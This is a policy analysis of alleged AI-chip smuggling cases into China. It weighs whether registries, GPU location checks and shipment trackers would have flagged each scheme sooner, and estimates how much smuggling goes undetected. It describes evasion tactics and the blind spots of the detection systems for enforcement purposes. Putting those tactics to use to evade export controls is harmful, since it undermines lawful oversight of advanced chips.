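Earthmade allegedly bought controlled servers from American manufacturers in 2023 and 2024, using false documents about who would use the servers. It shipped them to countries including Malaysia and Singapore, and others allegedly sent them on to China. Two Malaysian companies involved in the shipments paid Earthmade more than $176 million between January and October 2024, according to *San Gabriel Man Charged in $300M China Smuggling Case* (2026). An FBI official said Lui had allegedly sold the technology to the Chinese government, but the one transaction described in detail involves an unnamed buyer based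 in China.

In that transaction, Lui ordered 27 servers in January 2024 for about $7.6 million and allegedly arranged their shipment from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. According to the packing list, they contained controlled GPUs. In March, a co-conspirator allegedly emailed a Malaysian government official to say that the 27 servers had gone on to a buyer in China.

The price works out to about $281,000 per server. At that price, $300 million would buy about 1,070 servers with 8,500 GPUs. The servers in CRN's account of the Georgia case cost a similar amount, about $266,000 each, and were a model built for H100s or their successors, so Lui's probably had GPUs that could support a location check.

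Suppose the 27 servers reached Kuala Lumpur on 1 February 2024. With the default 60-day grace period, their 216 GPUs would have become overdue on 1 April. If the allegation is accurate, the Malaysian official already had an email by then containing better evidence than a missing report. But Malaysia did not yet require a permit to re-export such chips, and an official there may have had no reason to tell BIS.

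A flag sent to the manufacturer or BIS could still have come early enough to prevent some purchases. If the Malaysian companies paid their $176 million evenly over the ten months, they paid about $123 million after 1 April. Stopping Earthmade's supply at that point could have prevented most of the purchases made with that money, and flags on servers from 2023 might have come even earlier. It would have prevented fewer purchases if Earthmade had already received many of those servers, or if the manufacturers had accepted an excuse that a data centre was delayed.

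Earthmade's purchases would have stood out less than Janford's or ALX's, because a computer reseller has an obvious reason to buy servers. A registry would have helped more by connecting its sales. Each manufacturer may have seen only its own orders and the end users named in them, but BIS could have seen that one small reseller was behind all of them. If the first Malaysian buyer's GPUs never responded, BIS could also have questioned Earthmade's sales to the second. A new Malaysian front company would not have helped Lui much unless he also replaced Earthmade.

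A tracker would have revealed the diversion only if it stayed with the servers beyond Kuala Lumpur.

BIS's November 2026 rule would probably have helped here, because the packing list described the GPUs accurately. Lui would have had to submit the false end user for government review before the servers left Los Angeles, or lie about the contents too.

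## At which step would the first flag have come?

A location check would have raised the most dependable flags in these cases, but only at the last of the seven steps, about two months after the buyer received the GPUs. A registry could have raised some flags earlier, at the order or the export declaration, but usually only if an honest seller recorded the sale or an official compared two sets of records. A shipment tracker could have raised a flag sooner than a location check if someone had put one in a box that was smuggled.

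### The first flag in each case

The table uses the default rules, including the 60-day grace period. "Likely" means the alleged conduct would have produced the flag by itself, and "possible" means the flag also depended on something else. When the location check is used alone, its operator knows from sales records who first bought each GPU and when it arrived, but not who owned it later. The table omits the alleged Megaspeed order through Japan because it is unclear whether those servers were delivered.

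| Case | Registry alone | Location check alone | Both together | Shipment tracker | How the scheme came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro, Company-1 | None: one seller, consistent entries | Likely: switch-on, by 24 June 2025; no GPU responds | Likely: same date | Possible: transport, April–May 2025; only if inside a server | Vetting: holds and an audit by late 2024; charges March 2026 |
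| Singapore, 917 servers | Possible: arrival, May 2024; if someone entered a resale | Possible: switch-on, 30 June 2024; unless running near Singapore | Possible: May or June 2024; same conditions | Possible: onward transport, from May 2024; if it stayed with the servers | Anonymous tip, before February 2025 |
| Tampa, 400 A100s | Possible: order, about October 2024; if the seller entered the sale | None: A100s lack the attestation | Possible: as registry | Possible: transport, from October 2024; if an honest seller fitted one | Step undisclosed; arrests November 2025 |
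| Los Angeles, ALX | Likely: export declaration, December 2024 or earlier; GPU owner declares low-technology goods | Likely: switch-on, 30 January 2025; H100s silent | Likely: December 2024 or earlier | Possible: transport, December 2024; if the seller fitted one | Export records and a failed inspection; arrests August 2025 |
| Houston, first batch | Possible: export declaration, 25 November 2024; if in Hao Global's name | Likely: switch-on, 11–24 January 2025; H100s silent | Possible in November, likely in January | Possible: transport, about 26 November 2024; if Lenovo fitted one | Export: Atlanta detention, 24 February 2025 |
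| Houston, New Jersey goods | Possible: export declaration, March–May 2025; if BIS matched addresses or quantities | None: boxed until agents took them | Possible: as registry | Possible: storage, from 30 April 2025; several stop at one warehouse | Storage: informant, 10 May 2025 |
| Taiwan, Keelung | None: plausible owner and site | Possible: switch-on, from November 2025; depends on delivery dates | Possible: as location check | Possible: transport, days after departure; if insiders didn't know | Step undisclosed; detentions May 2026 |
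| Georgia, Thai orders | None: new buyer, no history | None: nothing delivered | None | None | Vetting, about February 2024 |
| California, Earthmade | Possible: order, 2023; if BIS linked several makers' sales | Likely: switch-on, 1 April 2024; GPUs silent | Possible in 2023, likely in April 2024 | Possible: onward transport, February–March 2024; if it stayed with the servers | Step undisclosed; arrest October 2026 |

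Either system alone would have had some chance of raising a flag in six of the nine rows, and the two together in eight. But the combination would rarely have raised a flag sooner than the better system alone. It would mostly have helped by covering more kinds of scheme and by giving an investigator a name and address to go with the missing reports. The exception is a GPU that responds from the wrong country, as the Megaspeed servers might have done if their Japanese buyer had declared them in Tokyo, because detecting that mismatch requires both a declared site and a measured location.

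*Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes the same three steps in four of the American cases: a front company buys the chips, false papers hide the real buyer, and a broker in Southeast Asia reroutes the boxes. A registry could raise a flag at either of the first two steps. A location check detects only the result of the rerouting, so its flags come later but are more conclusive.

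The last column overstates how much time tracking would have saved, because investigators first suspect something long before an arrest. The Earthmade flag would have come 30 months before the arrest, but the investigation may have started much earlier. The first Houston batch gives a fairer comparison because the date of the Atlanta detention is known, and the location check would have come 31 to 44 days before it. In the Super Micro case, the company's compliance team was suspicious months before the first flag in the table, but it lacked evidence that Liaw and Chang couldn't explain away.

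### How much depends on the grace period?

Any delay in acting on a flag has the same effect as a longer grace period, so the next table counts days from delivery to action. The columns for 30, 60 and 90 days assume that someone acts as soon as the grace period ends. The last two columns add a delay of 60 or 180 days to the default grace period.

| GPUs and assumed delivery date | 30 days | 60 days | 90 days | 120 days | 240 days |
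|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company-1's spring servers, 25 April 2025 | 25 May 2025 | 24 June 2025 | 24 July 2025 | 23 August 2025 | 21 December 2025 |
| First of the 917 servers, 1 May 2024 | 31 May 2024 | 30 June 2024 | 30 July 2024 | 29 August 2024 | 27 December 2024 |
| ALX's December GPUs, 1 December 2024 | 31 December 2024 | 30 January 2025 | 1 March 2025 | 31 March 2025 | 29 July 2025 |
| Houston first batch, 25 November 2024 | 25 December 2024 | 24 January 2025 | 23 February 2025 | 25 March 2025 | 23 July 2025 |
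| Hao Global's March pickup, 14 March 2025 | 13 April 2025 | 13 May 2025 | 12 June 2025 | 12 July 2025 | 9 November 2025 |
| Earthmade's 27 servers, 1 February 2024 | 2 March 2024 | 1 April 2024 | 1 May 2024 | 31 May 2024 | 28 September 2024 |

The choice between 30 and 90 days matters most in the Houston case. With 30 days, Lenovo could have known about the first batch three weeks before it took Hsu's deposit on the next 300 baseboards, and the March pickup would have raised a flag 27 days before the informant came forward. With 90 days, the flag on the first batch could have come as little as one day before BIS stopped the Atlanta shipment.

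A grace period matters less where a scheme ran for a long time. If Aperia resold its 917 servers at an even rate, 826 could still have been stopped after a 30-day grace period, and 646 after a 90-day one. In the Earthmade case, the two Malaysian companies would still have had about $141 million to pay after 30 days and $106 million after 90. But in the Super Micro case, even a 30-day period would have been too long to catch the spring shipments, which ended about 20 days after they began.

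The price of a short grace period is more flags on honest buyers. Suppose that 2 percent of large deliveries go to a smuggler, whose GPUs never respond. Suppose also that 20 percent of honest deliveries are still completely silent after 30 days, 5 percent after 60 days and 2 percent after 90. With *d* as the share of diverted deliveries and *h* as the share of honest ones that are still silent, the chance that a silent delivery is a diverted one is:

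P = *d* / (*d* + (1 − *d*) × *h*)

That comes to 9 percent after 30 days, 29 percent after 60 and about half after 90. Out of 1,000 deliveries, an investigator would have to clear 196 honest buyers at 30 days but only about 20 at 90. These shares are invented, and real ones would differ between complete servers and bare baseboards. Still, it seems better to use the early flag for something that takes little effort, such as a phone call or a pause before the next delivery, and to save the more laborious visit for buyers whose GPUs are still not reporting at 90 days.

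### If only Blackwell chips or exports had counted

If both systems had covered only Blackwell chips, most of the first table would be empty. The Tampa, Houston and Los Angeles cases involved older GPUs, and almost all the purchases in the Singapore and Earthmade cases came before Blackwell chips were widely available. Only the Keelung servers, which contained B300s, and an unknown share of Company-1's servers would remain in it.

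A system that covers only the newest chips can still expose a buyer who handles several generations, provided the buyer diverts some of the new ones early. It might have exposed Company-1. In January 2025 Liaw allegedly promised to ship 512 B200s by February. If they reached Company-1 on 28 February and went straight on to China, they would have become overdue on 29 April, four days after the assumed start of the spring shipments. Someone who acted at once could have stopped most of the $510 million worth of servers.

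Requiring registry updates only at export would miss different cases. Nobody would have expected responses from GPUs that ALX and Hao Global bought for use in the United States, so both systems would have lost those flags and any record of Janford's purchases. Resales within Singapore would also have gone unrecorded. But the location check would still have worked on Company-1 and Earthmade, and on Aperia if its suppliers' sales counted as exports. The Keelung servers might never have entered such a registry if Super Micro built them in Taiwan.

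An export-only registry would therefore have covered the largest alleged schemes but missed the small domestic front companies. That coverage wouldn't have lasted, because buyers would have had a reason to move their purchases into the United States. In the CyberScoop opinion article *We're only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg*, Jack Burnham, a researcher at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, argues that the law has a similar gap, because export rules do not stop Chinese firms from buying chips inside the United States. He argues that sellers should have to examine customers more closely, well before the goods reach customs.

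### How long might BIS take to act?

BIS can act very quickly. In the New Jersey case, an undercover agent was in the warehouse two days after the tip, and agents removed the goods the next day. But they had a U.S. address and a good idea of what was inside. A flag on GPUs in Malaysia that were not reporting would have given them much less information.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that its enforcement staff had "more cases and leads than they can handle". According to his testimony, *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), the enforcement unit had $122 million and 299 positions in fiscal year 2026, with 25 officials stationed overseas. That budget is about 5 percent of what Company-1 allegedly spent on servers. Kessler was asking for money, so he had a reason to describe his staff as overworked, but the workload figures also suggest that they were.

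The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 reports 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries, all but 54 of them after shipment. Officers posted at embassies and consulates did about 88 percent of the checks, or roughly 1,600. According to a proposed amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026), there were only 11 of these officers in 2025, and dozens of countries had none assigned. If that is right, each officer did almost three checks a week on average. At that rate, an officer could count boxes and read labels but would struggle to spend a day unpacking and powering up a server.

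GAO, Congress's audit office, reports in *Export Controls* (2025) that end-use checks rose from 1,033 in fiscal year 2013 to 1,509 in 2023, while enforcement positions grew from 171 in 2013 to 247 in 2024. That is about six checks a year per position at the start and end of this period, and the latest figures give the same ratio. BIS seems to do more checks only when it has more people. GAO also found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan and that its workload measures didn't include how long each task takes, so any estimate of the delay has to be rough.

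One way to make that estimate is to treat the flags as a queue. BIS also has to watch for goods reaching Russia and Iran. Kurland (2024), then a BIS enforcement official, testified that those two countries and China accounted for the overwhelming majority of its checks in 2023. Suppose BIS could use a tenth of its 1,840 annual checks, or 184, for silent GPUs. If tracking produced 300 flags a year that needed a visit, 116 would be waiting at the end of the first year, and a new flag would wait about seven and a half months. With 150 flags a year, there would be no lasting queue.

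BIS couldn't visit every GPU that stopped responding. Routine replacements among the GPUs under Fleet Intelligence would number about 450 a year, equal to a quarter of the end-use checks BIS carried out worldwide. BIS would have to clear those replacements through paperwork and reserve its visits for deliveries in which no GPU responded.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reported that it took an average of 62 days to process a licence application in 2025, although that year included a 43-day government shutdown. A reasonable estimate of the delay is therefore a few days if a supplier holds the next order, about two months for a desk review, and six months or more if someone has to visit a site abroad.

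A six-month delay would remove most of the benefit of tracking. In the Super Micro case, BIS would have acted on 21 December 2025, the same month its officer actually visited the warehouse. In the ALX case, it would have acted on 29 July 2025, four days before the arrests. With that delay, BIS could still have stopped only 193 of Aperia's 917 servers and about $20 million of the payments to Earthmade. A two-month delay would do less damage in the long schemes, where BIS could still have stopped 555 of Aperia's servers and about $89 million of the payments to Earthmade. In the Houston case, though, BIS would have acted only after the Atlanta detention.

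The buyer or its government can add to the delay. Kurland testified that BIS put 31 parties in China on its Unverified List in 2023 because they failed to schedule timely checks. The list names companies BIS has been unable to vouch for. At a later hearing, lawmakers asked BIS's enforcement chief about year-long waits for checks in China. The official had "not yet seen evidence" of requests being blocked for extended periods but agreed that a year did not seem reasonable, according to the Lokmat Times. Those delays concern buyers that openly gave an address in China. Most of the alleged front companies gave one in Southeast Asia, but a company hiding an empty warehouse there would have just as strong a reason to put off a visit.

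More money is probably coming. BIS had $235 million for fiscal year 2026 and asked for $450 million for 2027, including funds for 57 new staff to work on enforcement leads and prosecution, according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* bill would provide $414.2 million. Kessler wants 669 enforcement positions, 65 of them overseas. At six checks per position, they could do about 4,000 checks a year, and a tenth of those would be enough to clear the hypothetical queue of 300 flags. But BIS would be adding 370 enforcement positions at once, after adding 76 in the 11 years to 2024, and about 9 percent of its funded positions were vacant in 2024. The first flags from a new tracking system could easily arrive before BIS has hired the people to follow them up.

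### A missing chip is not necessarily in China

Most of the flags in the first table would have shown that GPUs were missing, but hardly any would have shown where they were. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy distinguishes three tasks: verifying that a chip is outside a restricted country, verifying that it is at a particular known place, and finding a chip with no prior idea of where it is. A fast reply from a chip to a landmark server in Malaysia accomplishes the first task and may support the second, but none of the three is accomplished when the chip doesn't reply.

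The institute also stresses that these methods let owners make location claims that others can verify, but don't permit surveillance without the owner's cooperation. An owner who doesn't want to make such a claim can usually keep the chip from responding. Showing that a GPU was in China would usually require a careless smuggler, a tracker still attached to the goods, or an honest registry entry naming a Chinese owner.

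In these cases, the evidence of a link to China came mainly from messages and payments. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that the defendants in the Super Micro case used encrypted messaging apps to discuss where in China to send the servers. The Houston investigators had wire transfers and a buyer in Shenzhen, and Earthmade's alleged co-conspirator wrote about the onward sale in an email. No plausible location check would have replaced that evidence, although an earlier flag might have led agents to look for it sooner.

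Whether a flag needs to show where the GPUs are depends on how it will be used. Nvidia can refuse to supply more GPUs to a buyer without knowing where 10,000 silent ones are. To prove an illegal export to China, a prosecutor needs evidence that the GPUs went there, or at least that the defendants intended them to. A fraud charge like those in Singapore requires only a lie to the supplier, so a GPU that isn't where the buyer promised is useful evidence. An investigator who assumes that every silent GPU is in China will wrongly accuse some companies whose GPUs are off because their electrical transformers arrived late.

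### The blind spots the cases share

GPUs in boxes, such as the New Jersey goods, are the most common gap. Avellar and Grunewald suggest video walkthroughs as a cheaper alternative to visits. An auditor watches a live feed and tells staff which rack to approach or which server to open. They warn that AI-generated video could fake the feed, so the instructions have to be unpredictable. But Company-1's dummy servers would have looked just as convincing on a genuine feed. At the end of a warehouse walkthrough, staff would need to power up a server of the auditor's choice and run the attestation test.

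For GPUs that predate the tracking feature, such as the 400 A100s in the Tampa case, a random request to return a few to an American office would work better, because trained staff would examine the hardware instead of relying on a key inside the chip. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that embassies would need secure storage for the returned GPUs. They add that an inspector without a list of serial numbers can still notice that a building couldn't hold the number of chips its owner supposedly bought. The number of GPUs without the tracking feature should shrink as older ones wear out.

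A running GPU with no outside connection is harder to deal with, because it is doing the work the export controls are meant to prevent. In the Keelung case, the owners of the 74 servers that allegedly reached China had no reason to connect them to a landmark server. Making each new sale depend on responses from the chips in the last one would limit the number of such GPUs but wouldn't affect those already in China. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy mentions a stronger measure, "region locking", which would disable a chip or slow its connections to other chips if it couldn't verify its location. This would work on chips that stay offline, but it would also affect laboratories that stay offline for security, and it is close to the kill switch that Nvidia has ruled out.

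People create the other blind spots. Company-1 could easily have filed a false but plausible registry entry, since it allegedly had forged leases to support its story. Exporters could screen corporate filings for hidden owners before a sale, as Avellar and Grunewald recommend, and ask the landlord to confirm the tenancy. Avellar and Grunewald also warn that international nuclear inspectors in the 1980s concentrated on the facilities Iraq had declared, which contributed to their missing its secret weapons programme. Officials could make the same mistake with a registry if they only confirm entries and never ask what is missing from them.

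Insiders at the seller appear in both the New York and Keelung indictments. Super Micro's chief executive, Charles Liang, argued that the company had been deceived, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*. Even if it was, a flag sent only to its sales managers would have reached some of the people prosecutors later charged. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS accredit outside auditors, which it doesn't yet do, to review how exporters vet customers and to carry out inspections. If exporters choose and pay these auditors, some will look for a friendly one, as Chang allegedly did inside Super Micro. BIS could avoid that by assigning the auditors itself.

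Finally, a flag may not stop the next shipment even if it reaches the right people. The Atlanta detention, for example, didn't stop Hao Global from arranging another pickup from Lenovo. More staff would help, but an automatic rule would be faster. Once a delivery was overdue, the seller would hold the next one until the buyer accounted for the overdue one. An honest buyer could end the hold by switching on the servers, and BIS wouldn't have to send anyone. Investigators who want to follow the next shipment to its real buyer would need a way to lift the hold quietly.

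## Do the prosecuted cases represent the smuggling that was not caught?

The prosecuted cases are a good guide to smuggling by companies that buy whole servers in bulk while claiming to run data centres. They are a poor guide to smuggling in small parcels, and they show little of the resale market inside China. It is hard to say how much this matters, because published estimates of undetected smuggling rest partly on guesses about how often investigators catch smugglers.

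### Which smugglers end up in court?

Most of these schemes reached court because somebody talked, as in the Singapore tip-off, or left a record, such as the messages on the Los Angeles defendants' phones. A group with loyal staff and no incriminating messages on its phones might never have been discovered.

Defendants also have to be within reach of the police. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, Grunewald and Fist (2025) write that people who smuggle chips from outside American jurisdiction rarely face penalties. They cite reports that BIS had only two in-house Mandarin speakers in May 2024, and that Chinese law and an agreement between the two governments limit its investigations in China. A broker in Shenzhen who buys through a Malaysian shell company could avoid prosecution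 even if BIS knew who the broker was.

Relying on prosecuted cases could bias the results about tracking in either direction. More careful smugglers might also have defeated tracking, in which case the prosecuted cases make it look too effective. This is a bigger problem for the registry than for the location check. The registry flagged ALX and Hao Global only because each company exported under its own name, and a careful smuggler would have used another name. The location check depends less on such mistakes, because a smuggler's caution doesn't shorten the time a GPU in China takes to respond.

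But the cases may also understate how useful a flag would be. Somebody noticed all of these schemes without tracking, so a flag could only have saved time. In a scheme with no informant or seized phone, a flag might be the only sign that anything is wrong.

One reported scheme, not covered by the prosecutions described above, shows what a more careful smuggler can do. Liu's 2024 article *Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling to China Becomes an Industry* described a $120 million order for 300 H100 servers by an electric appliance company in eastern China. As Grunewald and Fist retell it, a broker in Malaysia helped the buyer set up a shell company with a website and an email address. The broker also rented space in a Malaysian data centre and kept the real GPUs there for some weeks in case Nvidia's staff came to inspect them. The GPUs then went to China.

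A single location check during those weeks would have confirmed that 2,400 genuine GPUs were in the right place. Only repeated checks would have exposed the move, when all the GPUs stopped responding. Keeping the servers in place to delay the flag is also cheap. At 10 kilowatts per server and an assumed $200 per kilowatt per month, space for 300 servers costs $600,000 a month, so two months would have cost 1 percent of the order. The shell company would then have had a clean record to show when it placed its next order.

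### How much of the alleged smuggling has reached court?

The most complete list of allegations is in *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group. It draws on indictments and investigative reports covering 2024 and 2025 and leaves out attempts known to have failed. The list totals roughly 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, a unit based on each chip's speed at 8-bit arithmetic relative to an H100's. An A100 counts as about a third of an H100, and a B200 as about two and a half.

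| Alleged scheme | H100-equivalents | Share of total | In court? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro, Company-1 | 141,000 | 50 percent | Yes |
| Megaspeed's missing GPUs | 111,000 | 39 percent | No |
| Aperia and Li Ming, Singapore | 15,600 | 6 percent | Yes |
| Hao Global, ALX and Janford | 3,500 | 1 percent | Yes |
| Five schemes known from reporting | 9,200 | 3 percent | No |

The prosecuted schemes therefore account for about 57 percent of the alleged volume, and Company-1 makes up 88 percent of the prosecuted volume. Company-1 and Megaspeed together make up about nine-tenths of the total. Lui's case and the Keelung case came after Epoch AI published its list, but including them would hardly change the result. Adding the roughly 8,500 GPUs that Lui's $300 million might have bought would raise the prosecuted share to 58 percent.

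Both large figures are uncertain. The Megaspeed figure is the difference between the at least 136,000 GPUs the company reportedly imported and the about 86,000 that Nvidia catalogued at the company's sites. The other 50,000 might be in China, in storage or somewhere Nvidia didn't look, so Epoch AI's model lets the number diverted vary from zero to 50,000. The December indictment of Shao concerns an order through Japan and doesn't charge anyone with diverting those 50,000 GPUs.

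The Company-1 figure counts everything the company bought, but prosecutors gave a dollar value only for the servers allegedly diverted in spring 2025, which was $510 million, though they say that "most" of the servers ordered at the defendants' direction went to China. Counting only the spring shipments, and assuming they had the same mix of chips as Company-1's other purchases, would lower the prosecuted share to 28 percent. Counting all of Company-1's purchases and none of Megaspeed's missing GPUs would raise it to 94 percent.

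### How much smuggling has nobody noticed?

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's computing power for AI. The estimate blends two calculations, one of which starts from the list of allegations:

total = alleged volume × share that really reached China / share detected

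The share of smuggling that is detected matters most, and nobody has measured it for chips. Epoch AI assumes a median of 25 percent and a range of 10 to 80 percent, influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. This gives a median estimate of about 530,000.

The other calculation starts from sellers inside China. It multiplies the number of vendors by what each sells in a year, then adds an allowance for chips whose final users arranged the import themselves. The median estimate is about 700,000. The two results overlap, which is mildly reassuring, but both rely heavily on the same few newspapers, and some chips are probably counted in both.

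At face value, the prosecuted schemes account for about a quarter of the 660,000, or between a tenth and a little over half across Epoch AI's range. But a detection rate of a quarter was one of the estimate's assumptions, so that share is not a finding about enforcement.

The share of all smuggling that tracking would have flagged could easily depend more on the uncaught schemes than on the prosecuted ones. A location check would probably have flagged about 90 percent of the prosecuted volume, nearly all of it Company-1's. Suppose the prosecuted schemes are a quarter of all smuggling. The check would then have flagged about 82 percent overall if it flagged 80 percent of the rest, but 45 percent overall if it flagged only 30 percent of the rest.

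Grunewald and Fist estimated earlier that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. They estimated that their main route had 38 to 150 vendors, each selling 17 to 1,000 chips a month. Using the geometric mean of each range gives 75 vendors × 130 chips × 12 months, or about 117,000 chips, close to their median. They based the number of vendors on press reports and their own search of three Chinese websites, where they found 132 listings for controlled chips and servers. Some of the listings may have been fake.

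Epoch AI's figure for 2024 is similar, at 169,000 chips, but this is weak confirmation because it borrowed the CNAS ranges for vendors and sales. Forecasts have also been far off. In *AI chip smuggling into China*, Grunewald and Aird (2023) expected a serious smuggling effort to bring in about 5,500 chips in 2025, and at most about 200,000. Epoch AI's median estimate for that year is 280,000.

In a September 2026 study, C4ADS, the non-profit that studied Megaspeed's ownership, found 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, in about six months of purchases by Chinese universities and research institutes. It also found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. C4ADS warns that these numbers almost certainly understate the problem, because they include only chips that a document explicitly mentions.

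Some of the university purchases may not involve recent smuggling. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) gives the example of four A100s that a state institute bought through a supplier that was not an authorised Nvidia distributor. The contract does not show when the chips crossed the border, so they could have entered China legally before October 2022.

Trade statistics can point to smuggling without relying on informants or on reporters finding a seller. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. A smuggler has to deceive Malaysian customs but has less reason to deceive Chinese customs, because selling these chips is legal in China. At $300,000 to $500,000 per eight-GPU server, the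 $3.2 billion gap would equal 51,000 to 85,000 GPUs. However, countries often record the same trade differently, and the statistics don't identify specific companies or chips.

| Source | Period | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, list of cases | 2024–2025 | Chips in public allegations | 282,000 H100-equivalents |
| Epoch AI, model | To the end of 2025 | Detected and undetected smuggling | 660,000 H100-equivalents |
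| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | Detected and undetected smuggling | 140,000 chips |
| Juniewicz | 2024–2025 | Gap between Chinese and Malaysian records | $3.2 billion |
| C4ADS, trade data | 2023–2025 | Shipments it could identify | $13.4 million |
| C4ADS, contracts | July 2025–January 2026 | Chips named in contracts | 56 chips, $1.7 million |

AI models may eventually provide another check. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, published in November 2026, found numerical traces of Blackwell chips in six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group. It estimates that each training run needed roughly 500 to 3,000 GPUs. But the traces don't show where the GPUs were. GPUs rented in a Malaysian data centre, for example, would not have been smuggled into China and would have passed a location check.

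### Whole servers through data-centre companies

The lessons about location checks carry over best to this route, where a single buyer's silent GPUs can number in the thousands.

Grunewald and Fist gave only a 20 percent chance that smugglers were using real cloud companies as fronts on a large scale in 2024. Their scenario had between one and ten such companies, each buying 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs a year and diverting at least 40 percent. A front that diverted too many would look odd, because it would use little power, have few customers and never ask for repairs. If all of Megaspeed's missing GPUs went to China, it diverted about 37 percent of its imports, slightly below the scenario's 40 percent minimum.

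There can't be many companies like this, so BIS could follow up every flag against them. An undetected company would probably look like Megaspeed, with real data halls and customers, so BIS could make the same comparison between its GPUs that responded and those that didn't.

### Small parcels

The 50 shipments in the C4ADS trade data were worth an average of $268,000. The university contracts priced chips at about $30,000 each, so the average shipment held roughly nine GPUs, or one server. The closest prosecuted example is Janford's A100s, but Janford allegedly exported 400 of them in two shipments.

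A registry with a reporting threshold could miss this route. Grunewald and Fist drafted a rule that would require owners to report transfers of more than 100 controlled items in any three months. Even if one owner had made all 50 shipments, they would have transferred about 450 GPUs in three years, or an average of fewer than 40 every three months.

A location check would still work on each GPU, but someone would have to follow up when a single server stopped responding. Moving 100,000 GPUs in parcels of eight would take 12,500 parcels. If each parcel was flagged and needed a visit, the visits would use up almost seven years of BIS's end-use checks at the 2025 rate. An automatic hold on the buyer's next order would be more practical, though smugglers could respond by using more front companies. Grunewald and Fist say that setting up a front company typically costs a few thousand dollars and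 takes hours or days. Finding enough sellers would be harder for the smugglers.

Larger shipments can also pass through a country where nobody claims to be the buyer. In June 2026 Malaysian customs found 72 servers declared as "computer components" at Kuala Lumpur's airport, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes another shipment, declared as electric components, in transit between two Asian countries. If Malaysia was only a stop, a registry of Malaysian buyers would have had no entry for either shipment. Tracking would instead have flagged the GPUs as missing from a site in another country.

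### Resale inside China

No prosecution described here covers the Chinese market itself, although some of the prosecuted schemes probably supplied it. The Financial Times reported that over $1 billion worth of smuggled chips were sold between April and July 2025, which Epoch AI converts to about 24,000 chips. Company-1's spring shipments fall in the same months, so adding them to this total could count the same GPUs twice.

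Buyers and sellers in this market make little effort to hide. In a study for the data company WireScreen, Costello (2026) analysed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records and traced a network of 374 companies. Many of the records openly named Nvidia products.

Location checks and shipment trackers would add little here, because the GPUs have already arrived and their new owners won't connect them. A registry could help investigators trace a GPU back to its last registered owner. Many of the listings that Grunewald and Fist found included photographs, and a legible serial number in one would be enough to look up the GPU. Sellers would soon learn to cover the labels, but an investigator who bought a single server could still identify its GPUs by attestation, unless they were A100s.
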